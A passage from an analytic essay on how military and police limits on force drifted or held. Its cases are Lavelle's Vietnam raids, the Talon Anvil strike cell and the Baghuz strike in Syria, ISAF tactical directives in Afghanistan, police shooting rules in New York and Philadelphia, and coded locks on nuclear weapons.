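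His superiors' response to accurate information is better evidence for Lavelle. Clodfelter writes that after Nixon asked for daily reports in February, truthful summaries of the missions went up through Abrams and Laird to the White House. They covered 70 percent of the disputed strikes, and nobody complained. In June Nixon told Kissinger that he had explained protective reaction to Laird: "He winks, he says, 'Oh I understand.'" Two weeks later he told reporters that Lavelle's bombing "wasn't authorized". Kissinger said in 2010 that Nixon had never issued formal orders for the raids and that Lavelle had repeatedly broken existing ones. Kissinger's account can be true even if everyone above Lavelle wanted the raids, because informal approval leaves the written rules in force, and the person who acts on it can still be held responsible for breaking them.

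The dispute over Lavelle's rank has continued for decades after his death. An Air Force review board found in his favor in 2009, and in August 2010 President Obama nominated him for a return to four stars. The nomination died in committee that December, after Senators Carl Levin and John McCain asked the Pentagon to examine inconsistencies in records the board had not seen. In 2024 Congress restored one of his two lost stars through a clause in the annual defense act that entitles him to the rank of lieutenant general. The Department of Defense (2025) told the family's representatives that the advancement was actual, not honorary. Congress had relied on a committee under former FBI director William Webster, which thought Lavelle's earlier service honorable but would not say the same of his time in Vietnam. Clodfelter, who wants the fourth star restored, objects that this committee never examined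 essential documents that stayed classified until late 2015.

### Talon Anvil

Between 2014 and 2019, the United States and its allies fought the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria largely from the air. New York Times reporter Dave Philipps describes the normal procedure in the Fresh Air radio interview *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*. A team first watched a target to make sure no civilians were nearby. A commander with approval authority then decided whether to strike, sometimes with a lawyer sitting beside them. According to Lawfare, the more civilian harm planners expected, the higher the rank of the officer who had to approve the strike.

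Those ranks came down twice in 2016. Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reported the first change, which officials described as a way to speed up approvals. The coalition attributed the second, in December, to lessons from the first phase of the battle for east Mosul. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, notes that the coalition promised these strikes would get the same scrutiny as before.

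| Kind of strike | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
| Risk to civilians, until early 2016 | In nearly all cases, the four-star general at Central Command in Florida |
| Risk to civilians, from spring 2016 | For some of these strikes, the coalition commander or his deputy |
| Certain strikes, from December 2016 | Battlefield commanders at lower levels |
| Self-defense, throughout | The force on the spot, without the usual review |

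A secret special operations unit, Task Force 9, ran American ground operations in Syria. Its strike cell, Talon Anvil, had about 20 people, many of them from the Army's Delta Force, who watched drone video around the clock and chose targets. Sources told the reporter Dave Philipps that the cell grew impatient with commanders who refused a strike or told it to wait, and began to label most of its strikes self-defense. The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021) reported that by late 2018 about 80 percent of the airstrikes Task Force 9 called in carried that label. The figure comes from a single Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes, according to a longer quotation from the article on the blog Law in Action.

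American soldiers in Syria were usually well behind the front, but the self-defense rule also protected allied forces and covered "hostile intent" as well as an actual attack. The military used self-defense exceptions outside Syria too. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) quotes a 2016 newspaper report that the military had "routinely invoked" such an exception over the previous year, sometimes to help foreign partners when no Americans were directly at risk.

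Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who directed strikes, defends the practice in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). The Times reported that sergeants ordered most of the cell's strikes, but Bryant replies that a senior officer always approved a strike or delegated that power to a subordinate commander. He also argues that distance from the front does not matter, because gun trucks closing in on friendly troops are a threat while still miles away, and so is artillery within range. Approval for a deliberate strike can take hours, days or weeks, and those troops may be dead by then.

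These examples are persuasive. Bryant's third, an enemy commander who is known to be behind earlier attacks and is actively coordinating more, is harder to accept. It would cover much of an enemy's leadership on almost any day of a war, leaving few important targets for deliberate approval. In Bryant's view, such strikes are not a broad interpretation of the rules, because they "are the rules". If he is right, Task Force 9 may not have broken its orders, but the exception was wide enough to replace the deliberate approval procedure.

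A high share of self-defense strikes does not prove abuse, because most strikes may well be defensive when allied troops are attacking a town and the enemy is shooting back. But if 80 of every 100 strikes go through the exception, the approval ranks in the table apply to only 20, and requiring approval from a higher rank would not affect the rest.

Many people saw what the cell was doing, because pilots, drone crews and analysts on several bases shared its video. Some pilots refused to drop their bombs, and analysts in the United States argued with the cell over a secure telephone. CIA officers complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about some ten incidents, alleging that the task force had hit targets knowing that civilians would die. A former task force officer told the Times that the inspector general found all of those strikes legal. Larry Lewis, whom the Pentagon had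 hired to study civilian casualties, found that the civilian casualty rate rose every year and was about ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan.

Philipps also heard that bad strikes came in clusters when a new team took over. Members stayed about three months, and new arrivals learned on the job which strikes were too aggressive. The AWACS crews over northern Iraq had also rotated, but experienced staff flew with them to pass on local habits. In Syria, the newcomers seem to have lacked even the informal limits their predecessors had learned.

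Reports of harm often had no effect. In March 2017 the cell wanted to use up all the weapons on its drones before an offensive and told the drone crew to bomb a building it believed was an enemy command center in the village of Karama. The crew saw no movement there and preferred to wait. After the bomb hit, they watched women and children stumble out and counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. They reported this at once, but when Philipps later asked Central Command about the strike, officials told him it had never happened.

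General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, denied that he had dismissed such reports. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that he blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war", not negligence, and pointed to his order to publish monthly casualty reports.

### The Baghuz strike

By March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters in Syria were trapped with their families in a camp beside the town of Baghuz. According to Central Command, the fighters counterattacked on the morning of March 18, and the coalition fired every missile on its drones in response. At about 10 a.m., Syrian allies reported that they were in danger of being overrun and asked for an airstrike. A task force officer checked standard-definition drone video, saw no civilians and ordered the strike. An F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb and, about five minutes later, two 2,000-pound bombs on people running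 away. The task force logged the strike as self-defense.

A second drone with a better camera was filming the same ground for the air operations center in Qatar. Staff there saw women and children by a river bank and two or three men with rifles who did not appear to be fighting. The task force worked in such secrecy that the staff did not know a strike was coming. Central Command says the task force did not know about the second drone.

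An early assessment put the number of dead at about 70. When Central Command first acknowledged the strike, in November 2021, it said 80 people had died, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It said it was not clear that the other 60 were civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms.

Only the task force investigated the strike immediately afterward, and it concluded that the strike had been lawful. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, thought he might have seen a war crime. He ordered the air crews to keep their video and told his superiors that the task force seemed to be adding details to the strike log to support the claim of self-defense. His superiors opened no investigation, and in August 2019 he went to the Defense Department's inspector general. A team there found his allegation "extremely credible".

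One member of that team, Gene Tate, obtained two copies of the official casualty report. In one, a task force lawyer and an operations officer had written that the strike might have violated the law of war. The other, from Central Command, did not include that opinion. Tate says that editors later cut Baghuz from his office's own report and that his superiors forced him out in October 2020. A spokeswoman disputed his account and said the office had alerted Central Command soon after the complaint and criminal investigators 14 months after it. Korsak and Tate eventually wrote to the Senate, as Franks had half a century earlier.

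After the Times published the story, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 90-day inquiry under General Michael Garrett, as EA WorldView reported. The Pentagon released a two-page summary of its conclusions in May 2022. Shiel writes in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* that Garrett's review found no wrongdoing and recommended no discipline. Human Rights Watch (2022) asked to see the full review and criticized the lack of information from witnesses and an "overly elastic definition of combatants". The number of dead counted as civilians depends heavily on that definition.

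### Discretion, reporting or approval from above

Both self-defense exceptions came to cover far more strikes while their wording stayed the same. Lavelle's pilots could always strike a site that was "activated against" them, and Task Force 9 could always respond to "hostile intent". At Alaska Airlines, committees had recorded each longer maintenance interval, so investigators could later reconstruct the drift. Comparing the self-defense rule from year to year would have shown no change. Tracking the share of strikes made under the exception would have been more informative, especially if someone outside the unit had checked a sample of them against the video.

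Discretion was necessary for this growth but does not fully explain it. Someone on the spot has to decide whether an attack is coming, and Lavelle had a real problem because the linked radars had made his pilots' warning tone nearly useless. Clodfelter points out that the disputed missions lost no aircraft, and that a missile brought down an American gunship soon after the missions stopped, killing all 13 crew. Other people used their discretion to hold back, like the pilots who refused to bomb for Talon Anvil. The trouble came from letting the people who wanted a strike also decide, with no effective review, that it had been defensive. Someone else can review a unit's decision the next day, even if the unit was under fire and could not wait for a second opinion.

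Such a review needs honest records. In Vietnam the official forms were false, and even investigators struggled to establish what had happened. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 1973 that the Dong Hoi mission was the only one for which they could come close to proving that the enemy had not fired. Yet Lavelle's superiors had accurate summaries of most of the raids, so more truthful forms would mainly have informed Congress and the public. Poor reporting did more damage in Syria, where the unit that ordered a strike could also write the first account of whether the strike was justified, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking.

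Tacit approval best explains the Lavelle affair. Washington refused in writing to widen the rule but privately encouraged Lavelle to stretch it. His subordinates naturally concluded that he had approval from above. Slay testified that he did not believe Lavelle would be "such a damned fool" as to act on his own, and Gabriel assumed that the orders came with the necessary authority.

No comparable tape exists for Syria, only a long record of complaints that changed little. Senior commanders may have welcomed the results, since the Islamic State was steadily losing ground, or they may have believed the legal reviews that cleared the strikes. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the command's ability to examine a strike afterward had been "extraordinarily limited". A 2018 Pentagon review found that moving the authority to approve strikes down the ranks "did not directly cause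 any increase in civilian casualties", a finding that Bryant cites against the Times. The finding may be correct, but it does not cover how many strikes the task force labeled self-defense.

Nixon could have widened the rule in Vietnam openly, but he feared leaks and protests before his trip to China. On March 30, 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South. On April 7, the day the Air Force announced Lavelle's retirement, American forces received unrestricted authority to bomb the North.

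## Afghanistan: limits that changed with the commander

The self-defense exceptions in Vietnam and Syria grew while their wording stayed the same. In Afghanistan, the generals in charge rewrote the wording and published part of each version. A NATO-led coalition, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), fought the Taliban there until 2014. Four successive ISAF commanders each issued a "tactical directive", an order that added to the rules of engagement and governed when troops could call in aircraft or artillery. The directive was a written rule for a platoon leader, but it was closer to a discretionary limit for the general who signed it, because he or his successor could replace it.

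### McChrystal's directive

New directives tended to follow strikes that killed civilians. The Nation (2013) connects them to the bombings at Azizabad, Farah and Kunduz. General David McKiernan revised his directive within two weeks of the Azizabad strike in August 2008. In May 2009, American aircraft killed at least 26 civilians in Farah province during a long firefight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that Central Command found the strikes lawful but advised putting civilian safety first whenever troops faced no direct or imminent threat.

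General Stanley McChrystal took over in June 2009 and issued a stricter directive in early July. According to the Pulitzer Center, he had told senior officers that air power "contains the seeds of our own destruction" if the coalition used it carelessly. The International Committee of the Red Cross case file *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reprints the public part of his order. The order allowed bombs, rockets and artillery against residential compounds only "under very limited and prescribed conditions", and those conditions remained secret. A note added that commanders could still protect their troops in self-defense where no other option would counter the threat.

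One such option was to leave. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) gives the example of Taliban fighters who take cover in a family compound. The troops could break contact and wait them out. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the aim was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

McChrystal gave a military reason for restricting force more than the law of war required. The coalition would win by separating the Taliban from the population, he wrote, and every civilian death made that harder. He admitted he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation, so he asked troops "to internalize" his intent. The order therefore relied heavily on the judgment of whoever was approving fire, often an officer in a command post some distance from the fighting.

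British aircrews noticed little change. Royal Air Force commanders told AIN (2009), an aviation magazine, that the directive brought ISAF into line with procedures their service had long followed.

### Ganjgal

On September 8, 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police and a dozen or so American advisers entered the Ganjgal valley, near the Pakistani border, to search a village and meet its elders. Taliban fighters ambushed them from the village and the slopes around it. Five Americans and at least nine Afghans died.

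The advisers called for artillery repeatedly. In a passage quoted by the Long War Journal (2009), Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter under fire with them, wrote that commanders refused, "citing new rules to avoid civilian casualties". Captain William Swenson, an Army adviser who later received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, told investigators the same week that the directive had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult requests. The command post had told him that civilians were too close. He said authority to approve fire rested "at an echelon above reality". The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013) records these statements but did not examine the battle.

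The military's investigation cleared the directive. Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a reprint of McClatchy's report on the findings, describes a command post with almost no senior officers present. The base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. Two majors came and went, leaving a captain from the night shift in charge for more than four hours. The artillery fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and then nothing from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m. One of the majors gave four reasons for refusing more fire: he did not know where the friendly troops were, the targets were near the village, the radio was garbled, and the requests were inaccurate or incomplete. Only the second concerned protecting civilians. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) suggests that the officers were more afraid of shelling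 their own side than of harming civilians.

A different rule may have led to more deaths. A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer would not divert it because the request had not come through his brigade's headquarters and the aircraft had another job. The investigators called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" but said its consequences were devastating. They thought four of the Americans had very probably died during the hour or more it took to get air support properly authorized. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) attributes part of the delay to planning that left out the people who should have arranged fire and air support in advance.

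The directive still had some influence through what officers believed about it. *Rules of Engagement* (Amore, 2013), a critique of McChrystal's limits by a lawyer who had led a platoon in Iraq, quotes a less noticed passage of the investigation. One reprimanded officer said that the rules had not constrained him, but the investigators found that the perception that they were constrained "clearly existed in the minds of" leaders in the battle. Judging by its released text, the directive probably allowed the fire. It restricted attacks on homes, but many of the attackers were on open hillsides, and the self-defense note covered troops who had no other way out. A fire-support sergeant and an Air Force controller tried to help early on, but, according to the report as quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010), "higher echelons" overruled both of them.

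Swenson also said that the unit "started using fires more liberally" after the battle, although the directive had not changed. If he was right, the unit had been keeping to a tighter limit than its orders required, and loosened it after seeing the harm it could do. The directive most likely gave officers who had lost track of the battle a respectable reason to refuse fire support.

At Ganjgal, the officers who decided whether the self-defense exception applied were not under fire and might have to answer for dead villagers, and they interpreted it so narrowly that it no longer protected the people it was written for. In Syria, by contrast, Talon Anvil wanted its strikes and also decided whether they were defensive, so it interpreted the exception more and more broadly.

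### Limits that nobody had ordered

By the spring of 2010, troops across Afghanistan were complaining about the limits. *General faces unease from 'handcuffed' troops*, a New York Times article published by NBC News, reported their complaints. An Army major said that firefights used to last about half an hour because the Taliban slipped away before aircraft arrived. Soldiers said that the Taliban now seemed less worried about an American response and that fights could last for hours. A Marine lieutenant in Marja had almost stopped asking for air support, because he spent too long on the radio justifying it and the planes came late or not at all.

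Several infantrymen said that pilots often could not attack a building or tree line unless they personally saw someone firing from it. So some patrol leaders sent soldiers briefly into the open to draw fire once the aircraft were overhead. Navy fliers over North Vietnam had reportedly used themselves as bait in a similar way. Reid (2010), in *Petraeus to face soldier complaints over war rules*, describes another lieutenant in the same district pleading for a strike on a suspected sniper's compound. His superiors refused because civilians might be inside and nobody had seen a muzzle flash.

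Some of these restrictions do not appear in the directive's released text. Amore retells the account of a sergeant whose unit came under mortar fire at night and asked for an illumination round, a shell that lights up the ground and drops an empty canister. The request was refused because of possible collateral damage. On another mission, the unit asked for smoke to hide behind, and the gunners deliberately put it a kilometer away. The released text limits fire "against residential compounds" but does not mention illumination or smoke. Unless the secret part covers them, someone lower in the chain of command had added those limits.

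American practice let each level of command tighten the orders it received but not loosen them, as Martins described, so small additions could add up. Suppose that a general bars artillery within 100 meters of a house, and that the division, the brigade and the battalion each add 50 meters. The platoon must then observe a limit of 250 meters, which no one chose. Officers have good reason to add a margin, because an officer who approves a strike that kills a family can expect an inquiry, while nobody investigates a refusal that may let the Taliban get away. Practice usually drifts past a limit, but these incentives made it more cautious than the commander had asked for.

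Obama dismissed McChrystal in June 2010 over remarks that he and his staff had made to a magazine about administration officials. At the confirmation hearing for his successor, General David Petraeus, senators asked about the limits. *No Real Change Coming to Afghan ROE or Tactical Directive* (Grant, 2010) reports that Petraeus planned to keep them but stop overcautious officers from imposing their own stricter versions and slowing help to troops in danger.

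He did so on August 1. The version of the directive that ISAF (2010) released stated that subordinate commanders were "not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval". In a 2016 article with Christopher Kolenda, which the ICRC file also reprints, Petraeus wrote that he had found the directives "generally sound" when he took command, but that some commanders below him had been adding restrictions that led to missed opportunities to fight the enemy and made it harder to protect soldiers. After consulting his commanders, he stopped them from adding restrictions on their own.

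Observers could not agree on whether he had loosened the limits. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* thought the new directive could make air strikes easier. Ceasefire.ca's *Petraeus tightens rules of engagement* cited a report in Time that he had widened the ban on them. A retired Air Force general told RFE/RL that he saw "very little difference". The released text supports all three to some degree:

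| Directive | Air strikes and artillery | Exceptions in the released text | Could subordinates tighten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal, July 2009 | Against homes, only under limited, secret conditions | Self-defense, if no other option would work | Yes |
| Petraeus, August 2010 | The commander approving the strike must first determine that no civilians are present | Two secret conditions to do with risk to troops, and self-defense as before | Only with his approval |

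Petraeus also closed a loophole by making the limit depend on whether civilians might be inside a building, even if it was in ruins or had already been hit. So the central limit stayed about as strict as before, or became slightly stricter, while he tried to remove the extra restrictions others had added.

A ban on extra caution is difficult to enforce. The approving officer still had to decide whether civilians were present, and an officer who always answered "possibly" could refuse nearly as many strikes as before without breaking the new rule. The ban also hindered justified caution. A colonel who knew that families were sheltering in the fields of one valley could refuse a single strike there, but he needed a four-star general's permission to forbid strikes there by standing order.

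### Did the limits save lives?

Soldiers and commanders both based their arguments on lives lost. The troops said that the limits shifted risk from civilians and the Taliban onto them. An Army colonel told the Times that American forces were losing the fight on the ground "in the chase for a strategic victory". Britain's senior general in Afghanistan, Sir Nick Parker, conceded in July 2010 that NATO had "over-corrected", according to Amore. McChrystal acknowledged in his directive that restraint put troops at risk, but argued that turning the population against them would put them at far greater risk.

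The figures that each side could cite are hard to interpret. The Pulitzer Center noted that 102 foreign troops died in the war in June 2010, the most in any month until then. McChrystal's limits were in force, but a surge was also sending many more soldiers into Taliban strongholds, where casualties would have risen under almost any rules.

RAND's *Why U.S. Soldiers in Afghanistan Are So Frustrated* (2010) cited reports that civilian deaths were rising that year despite the stricter rules, while CBS News reported that the rules had reduced the number of civilian casualties blamed on NATO. Both can be right, because the Taliban killed most of the civilians who died, and a directive to ISAF troops could directly reduce only ISAF's share.

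That share fell. Petraeus and Kolenda write that international forces reportedly killed 828 Afghan civilians in 2008, or 39 percent of all civilian deaths. By 2012, according to United Nations figures in the ICRC file, the coalition accounted for 8 percent of civilian casualties. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since casualties usually include the wounded, but the gap is large. Civilian casualties from Western air operations fell by 42 percent between 2011 and 2012, though aerial operations still killed 126 civilians in 2012, including 51 children.

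It is unclear how much of this the directives achieved. The UN linked the overall drop in civilian deaths in 2012 to less ground fighting, fewer coalition air strikes and fewer suicide attacks. The limits may have reduced the number of air strikes, or there may simply have been less fighting to support. Civilian deaths per strike would help separate these explanations, though that figure also depends on what the pilots were attacking.

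Petraeus and Kolenda have a better argument against the claim that restraint gets soldiers killed. They write that between 2010 and 2012, civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent while American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 percent. If protecting civilians had simply shifted the danger to the troops, one would expect American losses to have risen. But ISAF had more troops in those years and had taken ground from the Taliban, and Petraeus's ban on added restrictions was in force for most of the period. The figures are evidence against a fixed trade-off between civilian and military lives, but they don't show that the lieutenants in Marja were wrong about their own firefights in early 2010, before he introduced the ban.

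They also do not establish that civilian deaths produce more insurgents, which was McChrystal's main argument. Kolenda argues that civilian harm in the early and middle 2000s did much to help the Taliban grow. His account is plausible, and he served in the war, but he and Petraeus were also defending a policy closely identified with Petraeus.

### After Petraeus

General John Allen issued a directive in November 2011, "putting his own personal stamp" on the campaign (ISAF, 2011). He told troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian, and that civilians were present wherever there were signs that people lived there, until they had evidence otherwise. He also told them to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties. In February 2013, after a strike requested by Afghan forces killed ten civilians, President Hamid Karzai forbade his own troops to ask for air support in residential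 areas. Allen's successor, General Joseph Dunford, backed Karzai.

McChrystal's limits had therefore outlasted him by years, although any of his successors could have dropped them. Each successor revised the text but kept its main idea. Had the limits depended only on McChrystal's conviction, they would probably have ended with his dismissal, when his own troops were angry about them and senators were asking whether they should go. But by 2010 most career officers had accepted the theory of counterinsurgency behind them, and the Bush and Obama administrations had both supported it. Karzai's government, a powerful ally, also complained whenever the coalition broke the limits. Few safety limits have such support. At NASA and Alaska Airlines, nearly all the daily pressure pushed against the limit.

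The support did not last, and in 2017 the new Trump administration loosened the rules for bombing in Afghanistan. In 2019 American and allied air attacks killed more than 700 civilians, the most in any year of the war, according to figures from Brown University's Costs of War project reported by Stars and Stripes (2021). The looser rules do not account for the whole increase. There were far fewer foreign soldiers on the ground by then, and Afghan forces relied heavily on American aircraft, so deaths might have risen even under Allen's directive. The generals' directives could not prevent the change because they bound only the commander's subordinates, and Washington no longer shared the view of the war that had led four commanders to keep them.

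## Replacing judgment with a rule or a lock: police firearms and nuclear weapons

Cases where institutions deliberately took a decision away from individuals are more useful for judging whether stricter limits hold. Accidents and scandals can show that one limit failed, but not that a stricter one would have held, and in Afghanistan too much else was changing to isolate the effect of the directives. American police departments restricted officers' discretion to use firearms in the 1970s, and researchers counted the shootings before and after. The US government began putting locks on nuclear weapons in 1962, although nobody can count any launches the locks prevented.

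### New York's shooting rule

Until August 1972, little apart from state criminal law restricted when a New York police officer could fire a gun. The law allowed deadly force to defend life or to arrest people for certain violent felonies, and courts rarely punished officers who went further. Often the only civilian witness was the person the officer had shot, and elected prosecutors needed police cooperation.

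The department then issued Temporary Operating Procedure 237. Officers had to try every other reasonable means before shooting. They could not fire warning shots or endanger bystanders, and they could fire at a moving vehicle only if someone in it was using deadly force by means other than the vehicle. A board under the department's highest-ranking officer examined every shot. By August 1976 it had judged 2,155 shootings, recommending discipline in 167 and classifying 26 as criminal cases.

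*Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (Fyfe, 1978) compares the reports officers filed in the 19 months before the rule with those they filed in the 40 months after it. Fyfe worked at the department's own academy.

| Weekly average | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired, for any reason | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Officers who fired to defend a life | 11.9 | 9.0 |
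| Officers who fired to prevent or end a crime | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Officers who fired by accident | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| People whom police wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| People whom police killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Officers injured in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Officers killed in the line of duty | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The steepest fall was in shots fired to prevent or end a crime, usually when a suspect was running away. Many of these had been warning shots. If officers who fired only warning shots are excluded, the weekly total fell by 15 percent instead of 30, from 14.6 to 12.4.

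Deaths and injuries among officers fell under the rule, although some police had argued that such rules would make officers hesitate when their own lives were in danger. Fyfe does not attribute the whole decline to the rule, because a radical group, the Black Liberation Army, had been trying to assassinate officers, mostly before the rule took effect. The number of deaths is also small, 16 before and 14 after. The figures are fairly good evidence that the rule did not make police work more dangerous, but weaker evidence that it made the work safer.

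Officers wrote the reports themselves, and some seem to have adapted their stories. After the ban on warning shots, Fyfe found a surprising number of accidental shots in the air by officers who had "tripped on curbs" while chasing suspects. The board usually recommended discipline for a warning shot but only a training class for an accident. But even if every additional accident was a disguised warning shot, these would explain only about a sixth of the fall in warning shots. Officers could also have relabeled shots at fleeing suspects as self-defense, the label Talon Anvil gave most of its strikes in Syria, but reported self-defense shootings fell too. The number of people police wounded also fell by about 40 percent, and a wound is harder to hide or relabel than a shot in the air.

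The timing is a more serious problem. The number of officers firing peaked at 210 in May and June 1972 and dropped to 175 over the next two months, most of which came before the rule, so some of the later decline may have been a return to normal. Police fired in 630 incidents in 1971, 803 in 1972 and 574 in 1973, so the first full year under the rule was only 9 percent below 1971. But the decline continued, to 448 incidents in 1975. Arrests for violent felonies rose by 30 percent between 1971 and 1975, so a drop in dangerous encounters is unlikely to explain the decline.

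In August 1973 the department issued a second order, which set up local review boards but added almost no new restrictions. Shootings fell again for about six months. Fyfe suggests that continued attention from headquarters, or more local review, may reduce shootings even when the written rules barely change.

The decline has lasted. New York officers fired 2,510 shots in 1972 and an average of 343 a year from 2008 to 2010, according to the IACP, an association of police chiefs. Crime and much else also changed in those decades, but there is no sign that the rule weakened. PERF (2020), a police research group, was still urging other departments to copy the ban on shooting at vehicles. PERF had added one exception after terrorist attacks, such as the one in Nice, in which the vehicle was the weapon.

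### Philadelphia drops its rule and restores it

When a city changes its rule once, as New York did, anything else that happened that year might explain a change in shootings. If a city drops a rule and later restores it, and shootings rise and then fall, any other cause would have to change direction at the same two dates, which a steady trend such as gradually improving training cannot do.

Philadelphia came close to providing this test. White (2000) recounts in *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* that the city's police manual had let officers shoot to protect a life or, after exhausting all other means, to stop certain violent felonies or prevent the felon's escape. In 1973 Pennsylvania narrowed its own law on police shootings. Police Commissioner Joseph O'Neill and Mayor Frank Rizzo complained that the legislature had not properly defined a forcible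 felony, and in December 1974 they abolished the department's policy altogether. Shootings rose by an average of 20 percent a year until 1980, when a new administration restored essentially the same policy. Fatal shootings then fell by 67 percent in one year.

White's own data cannot confirm that sudden fall, because they cover only 1970 to 1978 and 1987 to 1992. They do allow a useful comparison, because White separates "elective" shootings, at unarmed people, from shootings at people who were attacking with a gun, a knife or another weapon.

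| Shootings per 1,000 officers per year | 1970–78 | 1987–92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At unarmed people (elective) | 3.5 | 0.7 | −80% |
| At people attacking with a weapon | 6.2 | 3.7 | −40% |
| All shootings that injured someone | 9.7 | 4.4 | −55% |

Optional shootings fell twice as steeply as the others. A rule against optional shots should mainly reduce those, whereas if Philadelphia had simply become calmer, both kinds would probably have fallen by similar proportions. The earlier period also includes five years under the old policy, so the difference between the later period and the years with no policy may have been even larger. However, in 1985 the Supreme Court restricted the shooting of fleeing suspects nationwide, which gave officers in the later period another reason to hold back. Off-duty shootings fell by only 39 percent, compared with 58 percent for on-duty ones. The policy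 covered when officers could shoot, but not when they should carry a gun off duty or step into a dispute. In 1989 an off-duty officer shot an unarmed man in the back of the neck as he ran away from the officer's car.

Other things changed along with the policy. When O'Neill abolished it, he also moved the investigation of shootings from Internal Affairs to the Homicide Bureau. The Justice Department complained that the chief of detectives would not even admonish officers for bad shootings. In 1980 the city had a reforming mayor, Bill Green, and a new commissioner, Morton Solomon, who made several other organizational changes. Officers may have fired less because of the new leaders as much as because of their policy. The 1974 change is easier to separate from a change in leadership, because Rizzo had been mayor since 1972 and had favored rough policing throughout. But by scrapping the policy,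 he and O'Neill also let every officer know what they would tolerate.

White (2001), in *Controlling police decisions to use deadly force*, analyzed more than two decades of monthly figures, spanning both changes. He concluded that a written policy can work, mainly on elective shootings, but that a chief's personal philosophy can outweigh it.

Philadelphia may not really have restored a rule. Cory (1981), in *Philadelphia*, describes the 1980 rules as the city's first written policy on deadly force. White gives the contents of the earlier manual, which is good evidence that it existed, but he questions how far the department followed or enforced it. If officers had largely ignored the old policy, abolishing it should have made little difference, and the rise after 1974 would need another explanation.

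State law remained in force throughout. White cites another study by Fyfe, which found that Philadelphia officers were 37 times as likely as New York officers to shoot at unarmed people who were not attacking anyone. Most of those shootings broke Pennsylvania law, yet prosecutors charged none of the officers. The legislature had more authority than the commissioner, but he decided who investigated a shooting and whether the officer kept a clean record. His policy, like the generals' directives in Afghanistan, applied to subordinates but not to the person who issued it.

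### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A police department can learn from a bad shooting and try to prevent another, but a review after an unauthorized nuclear launch would come too late. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. The allies had the aircraft and missiles, and Americans were responsible for keeping the warheads until a war began.

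Members of Congress toured these bases in late 1960. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said the members had found "very little real custody" on the American side. In practice, the allies already held some of the weapons, and the Americans had what he called "token custody". The main safeguard was the loyalty of the soldiers who happened to be there. Holifield worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers would seize the weapons. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

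Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, later known as permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. According to a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from operating until someone entered a preset number. On some other weapons, a combination lock would cover the socket for the plug that armed them.

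Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a single deranged person. He was less confident that they would stop an organized group that had seized a weapon, because the group might find a way around the lock unless the weapon destroyed itself first.

An order not to fire works only on people who accept the authority behind it, so it would not stop a thief or a rebellious colonel. A lock prevents anyone who has the weapon from using it without the number that opens the lock, so control depends less on the loyalty of the guards and more on that of whoever holds the number. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it. The lock could therefore limit use strictly or hardly at all, depending on who held the number. If the president released it to the American custodian at the base, the weapon would return to the readiness and control it had before the lock.

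General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that had the code. "We can be disarmed in effect", he warned. Holifield also thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships would cause needless delay. Their worry was reasonable, since a lock meant to stop a rebel would also stop a loyal officer who had lost contact with his superiors.

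### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for these missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Each underground launch center later had a panel with eight numbered dials, which was part of the equipment for "enabling" a missile. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling to cocking a pistol.

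Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The launch checklist included a step to make sure nobody had dialed in another digit. Blair said the command worried far more that a working lock would delay a wartime launch than that someone would launch without authorization. When he told Robert McNamara about the code, McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" McNamara had been defense secretary in the 1960s and had believed the locks were working.

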